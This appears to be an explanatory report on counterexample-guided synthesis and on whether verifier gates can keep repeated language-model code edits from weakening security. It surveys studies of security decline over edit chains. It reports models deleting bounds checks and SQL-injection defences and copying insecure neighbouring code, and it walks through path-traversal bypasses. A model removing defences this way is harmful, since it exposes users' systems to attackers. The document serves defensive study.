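# Can counterexample-guided synthesis loops certify that repeated language-model code edits never weaken security?

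## What is a counterexample-guided synthesis loop, and what would it mean never to weaken security?

Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS) is a method from formal verification for producing a program that meets a stated requirement. A generator proposes a program, and a verifier searches for an input on which that program breaks the requirement. If the verifier finds one, it returns the input to the generator as a counterexample, and the next program must meet the requirement on that input. The loop stops when the verifier accepts a program. Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues built such a loop in *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs* (2006) for SKETCH, a language in which programmers leave holes in a program for the machine to fill.

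In recent versions of the loop, the generator is usually a large language model, which often edits an existing program many times. An edit that adds a feature or speeds something up may also remove a check that kept attackers out. A verifier can screen every edit to prevent this. Whether screening guarantees that security never gets weaker depends on how "weaker" is defined, and there are at least three reasonable definitions.

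### Propose, check, refine

*Program sketching* (Solar-Lezama, 2012) gives as its smallest example a program that sets y to x times an unknown constant. The specification, or written requirement, is that y equals x + x for every x. Suppose the loop starts with one test input, x = 0. Any constant works for 0, so the generator might propose 7. The verifier tries other inputs and returns x = 1, where the program yields 7 but the specification requires 2. The generator now needs a constant that works for both 0 and 1, and only 2 does, so it proposes 2. The verifier finds no input where the program fails, and the loop ends after two proposals.

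The method relies on a few difficult inputs being enough to determine the answer. Solar-Lezama calls this an empirical hypothesis and admits that some problems violate it, in which case the loop may have to work through every input. The hypothesis held up well on the AES encryption cipher, where the synthesizer found more than 1,024 integer constants after analysing only 600 candidates. The resulting guarantee covers only inputs up to a bound that the user sets.

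The assurance a loop provides when it accepts a program depends on its verifier. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (Jha and Seshia, 2015) distinguishes two queries that a generator might send to the verifier. The first is whether the verifier has a counterexample, and an empty answer means only that the search failed. The second is whether the candidate is correct, and a wrong candidate always yields a counterexample. CEGIS needs only the first, weaker query to run, so it can finish quickly with a program that nobody has proved correct.

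### A download function with two guards

Take a web service that lets users download files from one folder. The user supplies a name, and the program joins it to the folder's path and returns the file. In Python:

```python
ROOT = os.path.realpath("/srv/files")

def download(name):
    if ".." in name:                                # guard A
        raise PermissionError
    path = os.path.realpath(os.path.join(ROOT, name), strict=True)
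    if os.path.commonpath([ROOT, path]) != ROOT:    # guard B
        raise PermissionError
    return open(path, "rb").read()
```

A guard is a piece of defensive logic. Guard A rejects names that contain "..", the notation for "one folder up", because a name like "../../etc/passwd" would lead outside the root folder. Guard B works out where the path really leads and rejects it if the destination is outside the root. Both guards serve the property that no call returns the contents of a file outside the root.

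Guard A alone does not secure that property. A user can ask for "/etc/passwd", an absolute path that contains no dots. According to the documentation for Python's *os.path* module, the join function ignores everything before an absolute segment, so the root folder is dropped and the program opens the system's password file. MITRE's *CWE-36*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, demonstrates the failure with the same function and file, and advises against relying only on lists of bad inputs. A symbolic link (a file-system entry that redirects to another location) would also get past guard A if it were inside the root and pointed outside it. Guard A is also too strict, since it refuses a harmless file called "minutes..txt".

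Guard B is enough on its own, but its security depends on two details. The first is the strict option, which makes the program stop if it cannot resolve part of a path. Without it, Python leaves the unresolved part unchanged, possibly with links still in it. The second is the use of commonpath, which compares paths folder by folder. The similarly named commonprefix compares them character by character, so it would treat "/srv/files-private" as lying inside "/srv/files". Replacing commonpath with commonprefix would look like tidying but would open the neighbouring folder to anyone.

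An attacker can also act between the check and the opening of the file. *Traversal-resistant file APIs* (Neil, 2025) describes how a program resolves and approves a path, an attacker replaces part of that path with a link, and the program then follows the link. Checking paths first can be enough when attackers have no access to the local file system. It isn't enough for a tool that unpacks archives, for example, because unpacking an archive can create a link and then write through it. Go now has an interface that refuses such escapes while it opens the file. If we assume that nobody can swap links in that gap for the download function, guard B secures the property by itself and guard A adds nothing.

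### Many edits, and a gate

An edit chain is a sequence of program versions P0, P1, ..., Pn, each made by editing the one before. A gate is a rule that adds an edited version to the chain only if the verifier accepts it, and otherwise keeps the old version. If a language model deleted guard B while simplifying the download function, a good verifier would return the name "/etc/passwd" as a counterexample, the gate would keep the old code, and the model would try again.

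Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, built a gate for language-model edits after finding that security tends to decline over unprotected chains of edits. The gate accepts a candidate only if it passes the tests, adds no serious findings from a static scanner (a tool that searches source code for known vulnerability patterns without running it), stays within a limit on changed lines, and keeps the code elements listed as protected. If no candidate passes within the permitted retries, the previous version stays. After each rejection, the model receives a report in ordinary language that gives the type of failure, the constraint it broke and its place in the code. This report is looser than a counterexample in the original sense, which is a concrete input that refutes a candidate.

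### Three senses of "never weaker"

The easiest sense to measure is a count. Let V(P) be the number of vulnerabilities in program P. Chen and colleagues call a chain safety-monotone when V(Pᵢ₊₁) ≤ V(Pᵢ) at every step, and in their experiments a scanner supplies the number. So the count is really of reported vulnerabilities. Even with a perfect scanner it would be a poor guide, because a count ignores what it is counting. Consider two successive versions of the download function:

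- P4: guard B in place; error messages reveal the server's folder layout. One vulnerability.
- P5: error messages fixed; guard B gone, so anyone can read any file that the program can. One vulnerability.

The count has not risen, even though a grave flaw has replaced a mild one. The gate that Chen and colleagues ran is somewhat better than the bare definition, since it counts only critical and high-severity findings and also limits the scanner's risk score per thousand lines. It would probably stop this swap. But it still counts a critical finding the same as a high one, and an edit can lower the score per thousand lines by padding the file with harmless code.

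A stricter sense requires every edit to preserve a stated property, so that if the old version has the property, the new one does too. For the download function, this means that once no call can return a file from outside the root, no later version may allow it. By induction, if P0 has the property and every accepted edit preserves it, then Pn has it too, however large n is. But this requirement places no limit on edits to a version that already lacks the property. Suppose the chain begins with a version that has guard A but not guard B. The property already fails, because "/etc/passwd" gets through. An edit that deletes guard A is then allowed, even though it newly lets "../../etc/passwd" through as well. A gate can avoid this by requiring every version, including P0, to have the property. Old code may struggle to meet that requirement, because it may have known holes that nobody has had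 time to fix.

The third sense compares versions input by input: every input that the old version handled safely, the new one handles safely too. Benabdelali, Labed Jilani and colleagues (2018), in *Programming Without Refinement*, study the general form of this idea under the name of relative correctness. For a specification R and a deterministic program P, they define the competence domain of P as the set of inputs on which P does what R requires. In symbols,

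CD(P) = dom(R ∩ P),

where R and P are both sets of input-output pairs. A program P′ is more correct than P, or as correct, exactly when CD(P′) contains all of CD(P). One of their examples asks for a program that takes a natural number s and returns something between s² and s³. The program that returns s unchanged is right for 0 and 1. The program that returns 2s³ − 3s² + 2 is right for 1 and 2. Both succeed on two inputs, yet neither is more correct than the other, and an edit from one to the other would lose something in either direction. A count of successes would have missed the loss.

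On this input-by-input reading, deleting guard A from the version that has only guard A counts as a weakening, and "../../etc/passwd" is the witness. The relation is transitive, so if no step weakens security, Pn is no weaker than P0. It also implies the property sense, because if the old version was safe on every input, the new one must be as well. It doesn't limit the count of scanner findings, since a scanner may raise new findings on safe code. Lahiri, McMillan and colleagues (2013), in *Differential Assertion Checking*, made the comparison checkable by a tool, which looks for an input that passes in the old version and fails in the new.

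A stronger requirement is that the comparison hold under every specification. Benabdelali and colleagues show that this amounts to refinement, the classical relation in which a new program may replace the old one anywhere. For deterministic programs, the new version must give the same result wherever the old one gave a result. Most edits are supposed to change results, so refinement is too strict for a gate, and the choice of R has to specify which behaviour counts.

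If R requires only safety, a download function that refuses every request is no weaker than any other version, in both the property sense and the input-by-input sense. A security gate therefore also needs tests that the code still does its ordinary job.

### Misses, false alarms and a confusing pair of words

A verifier is sound if it never accepts a program that violates the property (a miss), and complete if it never rejects a program that satisfies it (a false alarm). Meyer's *Soundness and Completeness* defines the terms this way and points out that either is easy to achieve alone. A verifier that rejects everything is sound, and one that accepts everything is complete. If used to gate edits, the first would block every change to P0 and the second would let every change through. By Rice's theorem, no verifier can in general be both sound and complete for a sufficiently interesting property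 of programs, though a tool may still get particular programs exactly right.

A miss does more harm than a false alarm, because it lets a flaw into the code that every later edit builds on. After a false alarm, a good edit is lost, but the model can try again. Meyer therefore regards soundness as essential, but warns that programmers soon abandon a tool that raises too many false alarms. The warning applies to gates too, since a team that cannot get its edits through will be tempted to switch the gate off.

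Authors use "sound" and "complete" in opposite ways, so readers need to check which usage a source follows. The secure-coding guidance from SEI, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, calls a tool complete if it finds all violations and sound if it raises no false alarms, the reverse of the usage in this report. Electronic Design's *What's the Difference Between Sound and Unsound Static Analysis?* likewise notes that some people call a tool sound when they mean that all its findings are real bugs. Solar-Lezama also describes automated test generation as an "incomplete" way to validate a program, meaning that it can miss errors. Meyer explains that the words swap meanings when the goal changes from identifying good programs to identifying bad ones. People who build bug-finding tools therefore call a search complete if it finds every bug.

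This matters for the claim that a gate needs a "complete" verifier to catch a removed defence. Chen and colleagues write that replacing the formal verifier with scanning and pattern checks gives up "formal completeness" in exchange for practicality. That word covers two separate requirements. The first is that the verifier rejects every edit that breaks the stated property, which is soundness in the vocabulary above. The second is specification coverage, the extent to which deleting each defence counts as a violation of the stated property.

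Suppose the download function also checked that the user had signed in. An edit that removed this check would preserve the stated property, since still no call would return a file from outside the root. Even a verifier with no misses and no false alarms would therefore accept the edit. It would also accept deleting guard A while guard B remains. That deletion may well be harmless, but a team that wants guard A as a second barrier has to require it in the specification.

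Some omissions are harder to notice. The function above raises one error for a forbidden file that exists and a different one for a file that does not exist. Unless the surrounding service hides the difference, an outsider can learn which files exist elsewhere on the server without reading them. No single run violates the property. Jha and Seshia observe that certain security policies are not properties of individual runs, and a policy against this leak is one of them. A specification that ruled out the leak would have to compare the responses to two file names, so its counterexample would be a pair of runs.

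## Does security decline when language models edit code repeatedly?

Security often declines when language models edit code repeatedly, but the size of the decline depends on what the instructions ask for and how researchers count flaws. Requests for speed or new features tend to add vulnerabilities over many rounds. Rounds that report specific security failures back to the model usually improve security on average, though some defences still disappear. These individual losses matter more than the average for a gate meant to guarantee that edits never weaken security, because a single edit that does so breaks the guarantee.

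### Ten rounds without a gate

Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, started with ten small C and Java programs that did security-critical jobs, such as validating login tokens. Scanners and expert reviewers had found no vulnerabilities in them. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, then rewrote each program ten times in a row under each of four kinds of instruction: make it faster, add features, make it more secure, or just improve it. No human intervened between rounds. The researchers checked all 400 resulting programs with scanners and by hand.

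The average program had 2.1 vulnerabilities in the first rounds, 4.7 in rounds three to seven, and 6.2 in the last three. Feature requests led to the most vulnerabilities (158 across ten chains), and requests for speed led to the highest number of critical ones (37). Security requests led to 38 in total. Some edits removed existing protections. In one chain, GPT-4o dropped the bounds checks from a memory function in the first round to make it faster. In another, after vague requests to improve a database function, it stopped keeping user input separate from the query text, although that separation is the standard defence against SQL injection.

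The study's headline figure, a 37.6% increase in critical vulnerabilities after five rounds, is less well supported than these. It appears in the abstract, but the body of the paper does not show how it was calculated. The programs started with no known vulnerabilities, and a percentage increase cannot be calculated from zero, so the base must be an unspecified later round. The regression analysis also treats the 400 programs as independent observations, although all of them descend from ten originals. Some of the growth came from newly added code. One token checker gained password recovery and multi-factor login, each with its own flaws. These flaws raise the count, but the new version may still safely handle every request that the original handled safely.

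Chen and colleagues also ran GPT-4o without a gate on 24 single-file Python and Java samples of 25 to 392 lines. They used four similar kinds of instruction, which gave 96 chains of ten rounds, and counted findings with the scanner Semgrep. In 43.7% of the chains, the last version had more findings than the first. The rate was 52.8% for feature requests, 44.5% for vague requests, 38.2% for performance requests and 28.6% for security hardening, where every round asked for better security. These four rates average 41.0%, but they should average 43.7% if each kind of instruction had 24 chains, as the design implies.

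Chen and colleagues also ran 96 chains on each of three other models, counting only critical and high-severity findings. The share of chains that got worse was 10.5% for GPT-5-Nano, 6.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2% for DeepSeek-V3. The drop from 43.7% does not show that newer models do better, because the severity threshold changed along with the models. The average number of severe findings per program changed little, by +0.13 for GPT-5-Nano, −0.01 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and −0.13 for DeepSeek-V3. For the last two models, the edits removed at least as many severe findings as they added. Some chains would end with more findings than they started with even if the counts only fluctuated, and the share of worsened chains leaves out those that improved.

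Comparing only the first and last versions also misses any increase that a later edit reverses. With GPT-5-Nano, about 30 of 960 steps (3.1%) raised the count, but only about ten of the 96 chains ended with a higher count than they started with. Unless several increases fell in the same chain, later edits must have reversed many of them. A temporary vulnerability still matters if a team deploys the version that contains it.

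A separate model, Claude Opus 4.5, reviewed the same programs and found more reliability problems, such as resource leaks and unimplemented methods, in 42.5% to 52.5% of chains. These problems are not security flaws, and the percentages may be inaccurate. DeepSeek-V3's overall rate of 46.9% is lower than its rate in all six task categories, which is impossible for an average of them.

### One program in three requests

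Running attacks against finished code avoids some problems with scanner counts. In *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation*, Rawal, Chiang and colleagues (2025) started with 792 coding tasks that had functional and security tests. They turned each task into three conversations of three requests, all ending at the original goal. Expansion conversations add functionality gradually, editing conversations change the instructions midway, and refactoring conversations restructure the code. The benchmark, MT-Sec, has 2,376 conversations. The team tested 32 models and also ran GPT-5 inside three coding agents, tools that let a model work on files by itself.

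In the table, the number before each slash is the percentage of programs that were correct and secure, and the number after it is the percentage that were correct but insecure.

| Conversation | Claude Opus 4 | GPT-5 | GPT-5 in the agent Aider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single request | 51.9 / 12.7 | 51.4 / 10.9 | 53.0 / 14.8 |
| Expansion | 30.8 / 14.7 | 34.9 / 11.9 | 25.7 / 14.8 |
| Editing | 41.7 / 13.5 | 40.0 / 14.1 | 38.8 / 13.8 |
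| Refactoring | 47.7 / 11.1 | 44.3 / 10.5 | 43.0 / 10.4 |

The abstract reports a consistent drop of 20–27% in programs that are both correct and secure. The table shows drops of that size for expansion with Claude Opus 4 and Aider, but the drops for refactoring are much smaller. Most of the loss is also a loss of correctness, since the share of programs that are correct but insecure rises by at most a few points.

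Among the working programs by Claude Opus 4, the insecure share still rose from 20% with a single request to 32% under expansion, while under refactoring it was 19%. These percentages come from different sets of working programs, so they are only a rough guide, but they suggest that adding functionality is riskier than refactoring.

The drop seems to come from the difficulty of building on earlier requests, not from longer conversations. When Rawal and colleagues replaced the first two requests with unrelated tasks, OpenAI's o4-mini got 58% of programs correct and secure on part of the benchmark, compared with 56.8% with a single request and 38.7% under expansion. Requiring patches instead of whole programs also raised the share of correct but insecure programs for all six models tested this way, by 0.6 to 4.7 percentage points.

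Security reminders improved the multi-request results, but not to the single-request level. The OpenAI models did worse when every request included the reminder than when only the last one did. Some models wrote correct security logic early on, then introduced errors when they reworked it after another reminder. Apart from these cases, MT-Sec cannot show how often a model loses a defence it once had, because the tests run only after the third request.

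### How the best result so far hides regressions

Studies of iterative repair often report the best score reached so far. If Sₖ is the score after round k, the reported score is

Bₖ = max(S₀, S₁, ..., Sₖ).

The best-so-far score can never fall. Suppose a program passes 7 of 10 security checks at first, then 9, then 6. The best-so-far scores are 7, 9 and 9, so the score stays flat even though the last edit made the program fail at least three checks it had passed before. Reporting the best score is reasonable if a team keeps the best version and discards the others. But even the step from 7 to 9 may hide a regression, since the program could have gained three checks and lost one.

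*Does Fixing Break Security?* (Agyekum and Santos, 2026) tracked individual security checks across rounds of repair to Terraform code, which describes cloud servers, storage and permissions. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large wrote configurations for 458 scenarios, then revised them for up to five rounds using the security errors reported by the scanner Checkov. The study varied the prompts and sampling settings, which produced 5,968 timelines, each following one scenario from first draft to last repair.

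The average pass rate rose from about 73% to 83%, so the repair loop worked overall. The rate fell slightly from its peak of 83.4% in round four to 82.6% in round five. This drop is weak evidence of decline because timelines stop once they pass every check, which leaves harder cases in the later rounds.

The individual checks are more informative. Agyekum and Santos count a regression when a check passes in one round and fails in the next. One check can apply to several resources, so it can both pass and fail in a single configuration. Their loose count includes every check with any pass before and any failure after, while their strict count includes only checks that went from all passes to all failures. Regressions occurred in 13.8% of timelines on the loose count and 3.3% on the strict one.

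Both counts can be wrong when code defines two storage buckets. If only one is encrypted and a repair changes neither, the loose count still records a regression. If both are encrypted and a repair removes encryption from one, the strict count records no regression. The true rate for these checks therefore probably lies between the two figures. Agyekum and Santos prefer 3.3% as the conservative estimate, but it leaves out real losses for anyone who needs every bucket encrypted.

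Counting regressions loosely or strictly can change conclusions about models. In the configurations that gave the models retrieved security guidance, 32.6% to 41.2% of Mistral's timelines contain a loose regression, compared with 1.9% to 4.7% of Gemini's, but neither model has any strict regressions. The rates also depend on the denominator, since some timelines include no repair step. Of the 4,440 repair steps with check results before and after, 24.8% contain a loose regression and 5.2% a strict one.

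Large rewrites carried more risk. Steps with a loose regression changed 140 lines on average, compared with 54 for other steps, and most of the steps that regressed restructured resources. Chen and colleagues found only weak correlations between the amount of changed code and security decline in their single-file samples, so the pattern may not carry over to ordinary programs. In the cloud study, 36.6% of the loose regressions later disappeared, usually in the next round.

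### Scanner counts and security feedback

Scanners are an unreliable way to measure decline because they can flag safe new code and miss dangerous code that was there from the start. *Broken by Default* (2026) used a solver to prove that 90 pieces of AI-generated code were vulnerable, and the scanner CodeQL flagged none of them. *Position* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of scanners disagreeing. A program decodes data from an attacker in a way that lets the attacker run code. Bandit, a Python scanner, flags it, but CodeQL loses track of the data inside an error-handling block and reports nothing. Scanners also tend to miss edits that only delete a guard, so an unchanged number of warnings is poor evidence that the code's defences are still in place.

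Repeated editing can improve security with better feedback. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) describes FALCON, a repair loop that pairs an attacker with a verifier. Over five rounds with GPT-5.4-mini, the share of programs that were both functional and secure rose from 61.34% to 86.55% on tests hidden from the loop. FALCON's own estimate of the secure share rose by 33.3 points, compared with 25.2 on the hidden tests, so its feedback was useful but overstated the progress. *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion* (2025) reports smaller gains from three rounds of self-correction, about 8 to 12 points depending on the model.

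Such gains may be harder to get in larger projects. *Detect--Repair--Verify for LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found the clearest improvements when the model repaired a single file. The loop was less stable at project level, where later rounds often dealt with side effects of earlier repairs. This is a reason to be cautious about all the small-sample results, including the encouraging ones.

### Frontier models and real repositories

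There is little direct evidence on current frontier models. Jha et al. (2026), in *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, observe that most security evaluations assess individual turns and overlook repeated sessions. No study yet seems to have run security tests on every version of the code a current frontier model produces over a long chain of edits.

Strong models still struggle to keep code working over long chains of edits. In *SWE-Milestone* (2026), scores fell from over 80% on isolated tasks to at most 38% when agents had to keep developing the same software, as unresolved regressions accumulated. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), nine frontier models built on their own code for 5 to 15 steps, and they often passed individual steps but seldom completed a whole task. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) found that better prompts improved the code's initial quality but did not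 stop it from declining. None of these benchmarks measures security, but a model that breaks working features while adding others could break a security check in the same way, so it is hard to assume that newer models have outgrown the problem.

The initial code is often insecure too. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested six frontier agents on 450 tasks whose instructions never mentioned security. The agents produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but the best agent, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure for only 25.1%. Many real chains of edits may therefore begin with a version that already lacks the security property a gate is supposed to preserve.

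Existing flaws can also spread to new code. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, asked agents to fill in missing code in real C and C++ projects. They prepared two versions of each project, identical except that similar code elsewhere in the project was secure in one and insecure in the other. Five frontier models all wrote secure code less often in the insecure version, by 35.4 percentage points on average. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the share of secure completions fell from 91% to 42%. Yet the agents identified the flaw in about 70% of cases when asked to review their own vulnerable code.

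This experiment covers a single step, but it suggests that a decline could compound, because a flaw that gets past the gate becomes an example for later edits. Secure code can have the opposite effect. In a separate test with web applications, secure neighbouring code raised the share of correct and secure results by 4.4 percentage points compared with no neighbouring code, while insecure neighbouring code lowered it by 3.4.

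In real repositories, most individual changes don't alter the number of security issues that scanners report. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) examined 2,528 files that agents had refactored. Bandit's security findings were unchanged in 91.8% of them, while 4.7% gained new findings and 3.5% lost old ones. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) found no net change in the number of vulnerabilities for 93% to 100% of the "silent" pull requests from each agent it studied. These results look far milder than those of the GPT-4o experiments, but they cover single changes, and a small excess of new findings over removed ones can add up over hundreds of edits.

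*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) tracked issues from 302,600 AI-authored commits and found that 22.7% of them were still present in the latest version of the repository. But 89.3% of the issues were code smells, which make code harder to maintain, so the survival rate is weak evidence about security in particular.

Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) found the clearest sign of a continuing rise in security findings in *SWE-chat*, a collection of almost 18,000 coding sessions from more than 700 public repositories, with data up to September 2026. They ran Semgrep before and after each commit. When agents wrote practically all the code, commits introduced 0.47 findings per 1,000 added lines and fixed 0.08. When humans wrote all of it, the figures were 0.12 and 0.04. Findings therefore also accumulated when humans wrote the code, but at only about a fifth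 of the rate.

Human involvement may account for part of that difference. Sessions in which people and agents both contributed code introduced only 0.15 findings per 1,000 lines, and users interrupted or corrected the agent on about half of all turns across the dataset. The experiments by Shukla and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues had no such corrections, so they probably overstate how much security declines when people supervise the work. But the comparison is uncontrolled, because developers chose when to hand work to agents and may have given them different kinds of tasks from those they kept.

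## What does the classical loop guarantee, and on what assumptions?

The classical loop guarantees that every program it accepts satisfies the stated property and that the loop stops after finitely many rounds. The first guarantee requires only a sound verifier. The second depends mainly on the generator, which must have a finite set of candidates and never repeat one that a counterexample has refuted. Either guarantee can hold without the other, so a loop may run forever despite a sound verifier, or stop and return a flawed program.

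### The problem and the algorithm

The task is to find a program P in a class C of candidates such that a property φ holds on every input x:

∃P ∈ C ∀x φ(P, x).

Solar-Lezama and colleagues worked on a version in which everything is finite. A sketch with k bits of holes stands for 2ᵏ programs, and m bits of input allow 2ᵐ inputs. Trying every program on every input would settle the question, but would take far too long. Their algorithm instead alternates between two SAT solvers, tools that search for values that make a logical formula true:

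1. Start with a small set E of inputs, such as one random input.
2. The generator looks for a candidate P that satisfies φ(P, x) for every x in E. If there is none, the loop stops and reports that C contains no solution.
3. The verifier looks for an input x on which P violates φ. If it finds none, the loop stops and returns P.
4. Otherwise x joins E, and the loop returns to step 2.

Each solver handles a simpler problem than the original. Step 2 searches over programs with the inputs fixed, and step 3 searches over inputs with the program fixed.

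Solar-Lezama's *Introduction to Program Synthesis* (2018) traces the name CEGIS to a 2008 paper by Solar-Lezama, Bodik and Jones. The loop's closest predecessor is counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, which checks a simplified model of a system and makes the model more precise when it produces counterexamples that cannot occur in the real system. The loop also draws on older research into learning formal languages from examples.

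Researchers can replace either half of the loop because the two are separate. *Reasoning about Transactional Isolation Levels with Isolde* (2026) uses two solvers to construct database histories that a given isolation level forbids. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) uses a learner and a verifier to find certificates that a system meets its requirements.

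### A length check in four rounds

Suppose a program copies input into a 16-byte buffer and needs a check that accepts exactly the inputs of length at most 16. The sketch accepts an input when its length is at most k, and the generator chooses k from 0 to 31. The loop starts with no inputs in E, so the generator can propose any k first.

| Round | Proposed k | Counterexample | Error | Candidates removed | Candidates left |
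|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | length 20 | wrongly accepts | 20–31 | 0–19 |
| 2 | 19 | length 17 | wrongly accepts | 17–19 | 0–16 |
| 3 | 3 | length 16 | wrongly rejects | 0–15 | 16 |
| 4 | 16 | none | none | none | 16 |

A counterexample removes every candidate that fails on the same input, including candidates that nobody has tried. Length 20 refutes 31 and eleven other candidates. The verifier's choice of counterexample also affects the speed. If the verifier had returned length 17 in the first round, that would have removed every candidate from 17 to 31 and saved a round.

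In some problems, each counterexample eliminates few candidates. Solar-Lezama describes a sketch that must choose a constant c so that x never equals y + c. No constant works, but each pair of inputs rules out only the constant x − y. With 32 possible constants, the loop needs 32 counterexamples before it can report failure. A login check with a hidden back-door password poses a similar problem. It behaves correctly on almost every input, and finding one such password does not rule out a program with a different one.

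### What acceptance proves

The loop returns P only when the verifier finds no violation. If the verifier is sound, P therefore satisfies φ on every input. This guarantee does not depend on how the generator found P, so it also holds for random guesses or a language model's proposals.

The argument fails if the verifier overlooks inputs. A verifier that tried only lengths 0 to 16 would accept k = 31 in the first round, because 31 gives the right answer for all of them. Jha and Seshia distinguish the correctness query, which never misses a flaw, from the weaker counterexample query, which is the only one of the two that such a verifier can answer. They define standard CEGIS with the weaker query because some verification problems are undecidable.

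The early sketching results show how narrow the checked range can be. Solar-Lezama validated most of the integer benchmarks only on inputs from 0 to 8. The resulting programs were also correct beyond that range, but only manual inspection could establish this. In *The Sketching Approach to Program Synthesis* (Solar-Lezama, 2009), the synthesizer completed a barrier, which makes parallel threads wait for one another, in under three minutes, but the proof covered only three threads passing the barrier three times.

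A report that no solution exists depends on different assumptions, namely that the generator has searched the whole class and that every counterexample is genuine. Suppose the verifier wrongly required the length check to reject inputs of length 12. That one false counterexample would remove every candidate from 12 upwards, including the correct one. A later, genuine counterexample of length 16 would remove the rest, and the loop would wrongly report that no solution exists.

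*Recursive Program Synthesis from Sketches and Mixed-Quantifier Properties* (2026) describes a synthesizer that turns each counterexample into a constraint on the program's syntax, which lets it discard many candidates without running them. The synthesizer reports failure once it has ruled out every candidate. That report is right only if the constraints never exclude a correct program.

### Why the loop ends

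Once a counterexample is in E, step 2 cannot return any program that fails on it. Every failed round therefore rules out at least one candidate. It also adds a new input to E, since the candidate had already passed on everything there. The number of counterexamples therefore can't exceed the smaller of the number of candidates and the number of inputs. Solar-Lezama states the bound as the larger of the two, but the argument supports the smaller.

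Either number can be enormous, so the proof of termination gives little indication of how long a run will take. In the original AES experiment by Solar-Lezama and colleagues, the unknown constants came to 32,768 bits, which allows 2³²⁷⁶⁸ combinations. The loop needed 655 rounds because each input helped fill in only a few entries of the cipher's lookup tables. Verification took 66 of the 79 minutes.

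Most problems in the later tests needed far fewer rounds. Across Solar-Lezama's benchmarks, the number of rounds grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of distinct candidates, which explained about two-thirds of the variation. This suggests that a typical counterexample removes a sizeable fraction of the remaining candidates. The worst benchmark added two 4-bit numbers with a lookup table and took as many rounds as there were inputs, because each input revealed only one table entry.

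The theorem also covers edits to ordinary code, since there are only finitely many source files below a given size. But the bound is far too large to guarantee an edit in a practical amount of time.

Termination also depends on keeping every counterexample. A generator that kept only the latest one could propose 31, then 3, then 31 again, and never reach 16. A SAT solver avoids this because each counterexample becomes a constraint that every later proposal must satisfy, whereas a language model can propose something that fails on a counterexample already in its prompt.

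*Oriented Metrics for Bottom-Up Enumerative Synthesis* (2025) proves correctness and termination separately. One lemma states that the algorithm never explores the same program in two rounds, another that its result is correct if it terminates, and a third that it terminates under additional conditions.

### Other questions for the verifier

CEGIS belongs to a family of methods that Jha and Seshia call oracle-guided inductive synthesis. In these methods, a generator sends queries to an oracle, which can be a solver or a person. Besides counterexamples, the generator can request an example of correct behaviour (a positive witness query) or check whether a particular input is among the correct ones (a membership query).

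A distinguishing-input query is useful when a whole program is hard to check. The query takes the generator's current candidate and the examples so far, and searches for a different program that fits the same examples and an input on which the two programs give different results. Suppose the length check must accept length 16 and reject length 20, and the current candidate accepts lengths up to 17. A program that accepts lengths up to 16 also fits both examples, but it rejects length 17. A person can then say whether the check should accept length 17, without writing a full specification.

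This continues until only one candidate fits. Even then, the answers show only that no other program in the class fits the examples. If the class contains no correct program, the remaining candidate is also wrong, so the method must still end with a correctness query. Jha and Seshia mention malware deobfuscation as a use for this approach, because checking correctness there takes a lot of effort.

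### How few counterexamples could be enough?

Two examples are enough to single out k = 16: the check must accept length 16 and reject length 17. The run above used three counterexamples because length 20 was less informative than length 17. Jha and Seshia relate this minimum to the teaching dimension, a measure from learning theory. For a class C, it is the number of examples that a perfectly helpful teacher needs to single out the hardest program in the class:

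TD(C) = max over c in C of (the length of the shortest list of examples that only c fits).

It is 2 for the length check. In general it can be as high as |C| − 1, so even the best examples may remove only one wrong candidate each.

Choosing the smallest set of examples is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Jha and Seshia prove this using the set cover problem, which asks for the fewest sets that together contain every item in a collection. Here the items are the wrong candidates, and each example covers the candidates it refutes.

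They also state that the teaching dimension is a lower bound on the number of counterexamples a CEGIS loop needs. This holds if the examples alone must single out the answer, but a loop can also stop because a sound verifier accepts its guess. Suppose there are 100 file names, and the candidates are an empty filter, which blocks nothing, and 100 filters that each block a different name. Singling out the empty filter by examples takes 100 of them, one for each name it must allow. A loop that proposes the empty filter first needs at most one counterexample, because the verifier either accepts the filter or returns the one name to block.

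### Infinite classes

With infinitely many candidates, the loop may never end. Solar-Lezama gives a sketch with one unknown integer whose binary digits must alternate between 0 and 1 at every position. For any finite list of positions, some integer has the right digits, so the generator can always propose another candidate. But no integer has the right digits at every position, so the verifier can always find another counterexample.

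Jha and Seshia ask whether better counterexamples would help. In their model, a program accepts or rejects natural numbers. The generator receives a stream of inputs that a correct program accepts, and the verifier returns inputs that the candidate wrongly accepts. The generator succeeds if it settles on the right program after finitely many examples, even if it doesn't recognise that it has done so. This is a weaker requirement than termination.

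The table gives their results for each kind of verifier, compared with one that may return any counterexample.

| Counterexamples returned | Unlimited memory | Finite memory |
|---|---|---|
| Always the smallest | Learns the same classes | Learns the same classes |
| Only those below a fixed size | Learns fewer | Learns fewer |
| Only those smaller than some correct input already seen | Learns fewer | Loses some classes, gains others |

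Asking for the smallest counterexample does not expand what the generator can learn, because the generator can find the smallest one from any counterexample it receives. Given a counterexample of 20, for instance, it can submit test programs that each accept a single smaller number and see which ones the verifier refutes. Jha and Seshia's *Are There Good Mistakes?* (2014) gives the example of a program that must recognise the points inside a rectangle. The smallest counterexamples lie just outside the edges and reveal the boundary, but the generator can also learn the rectangle from arbitrary counterexamples.

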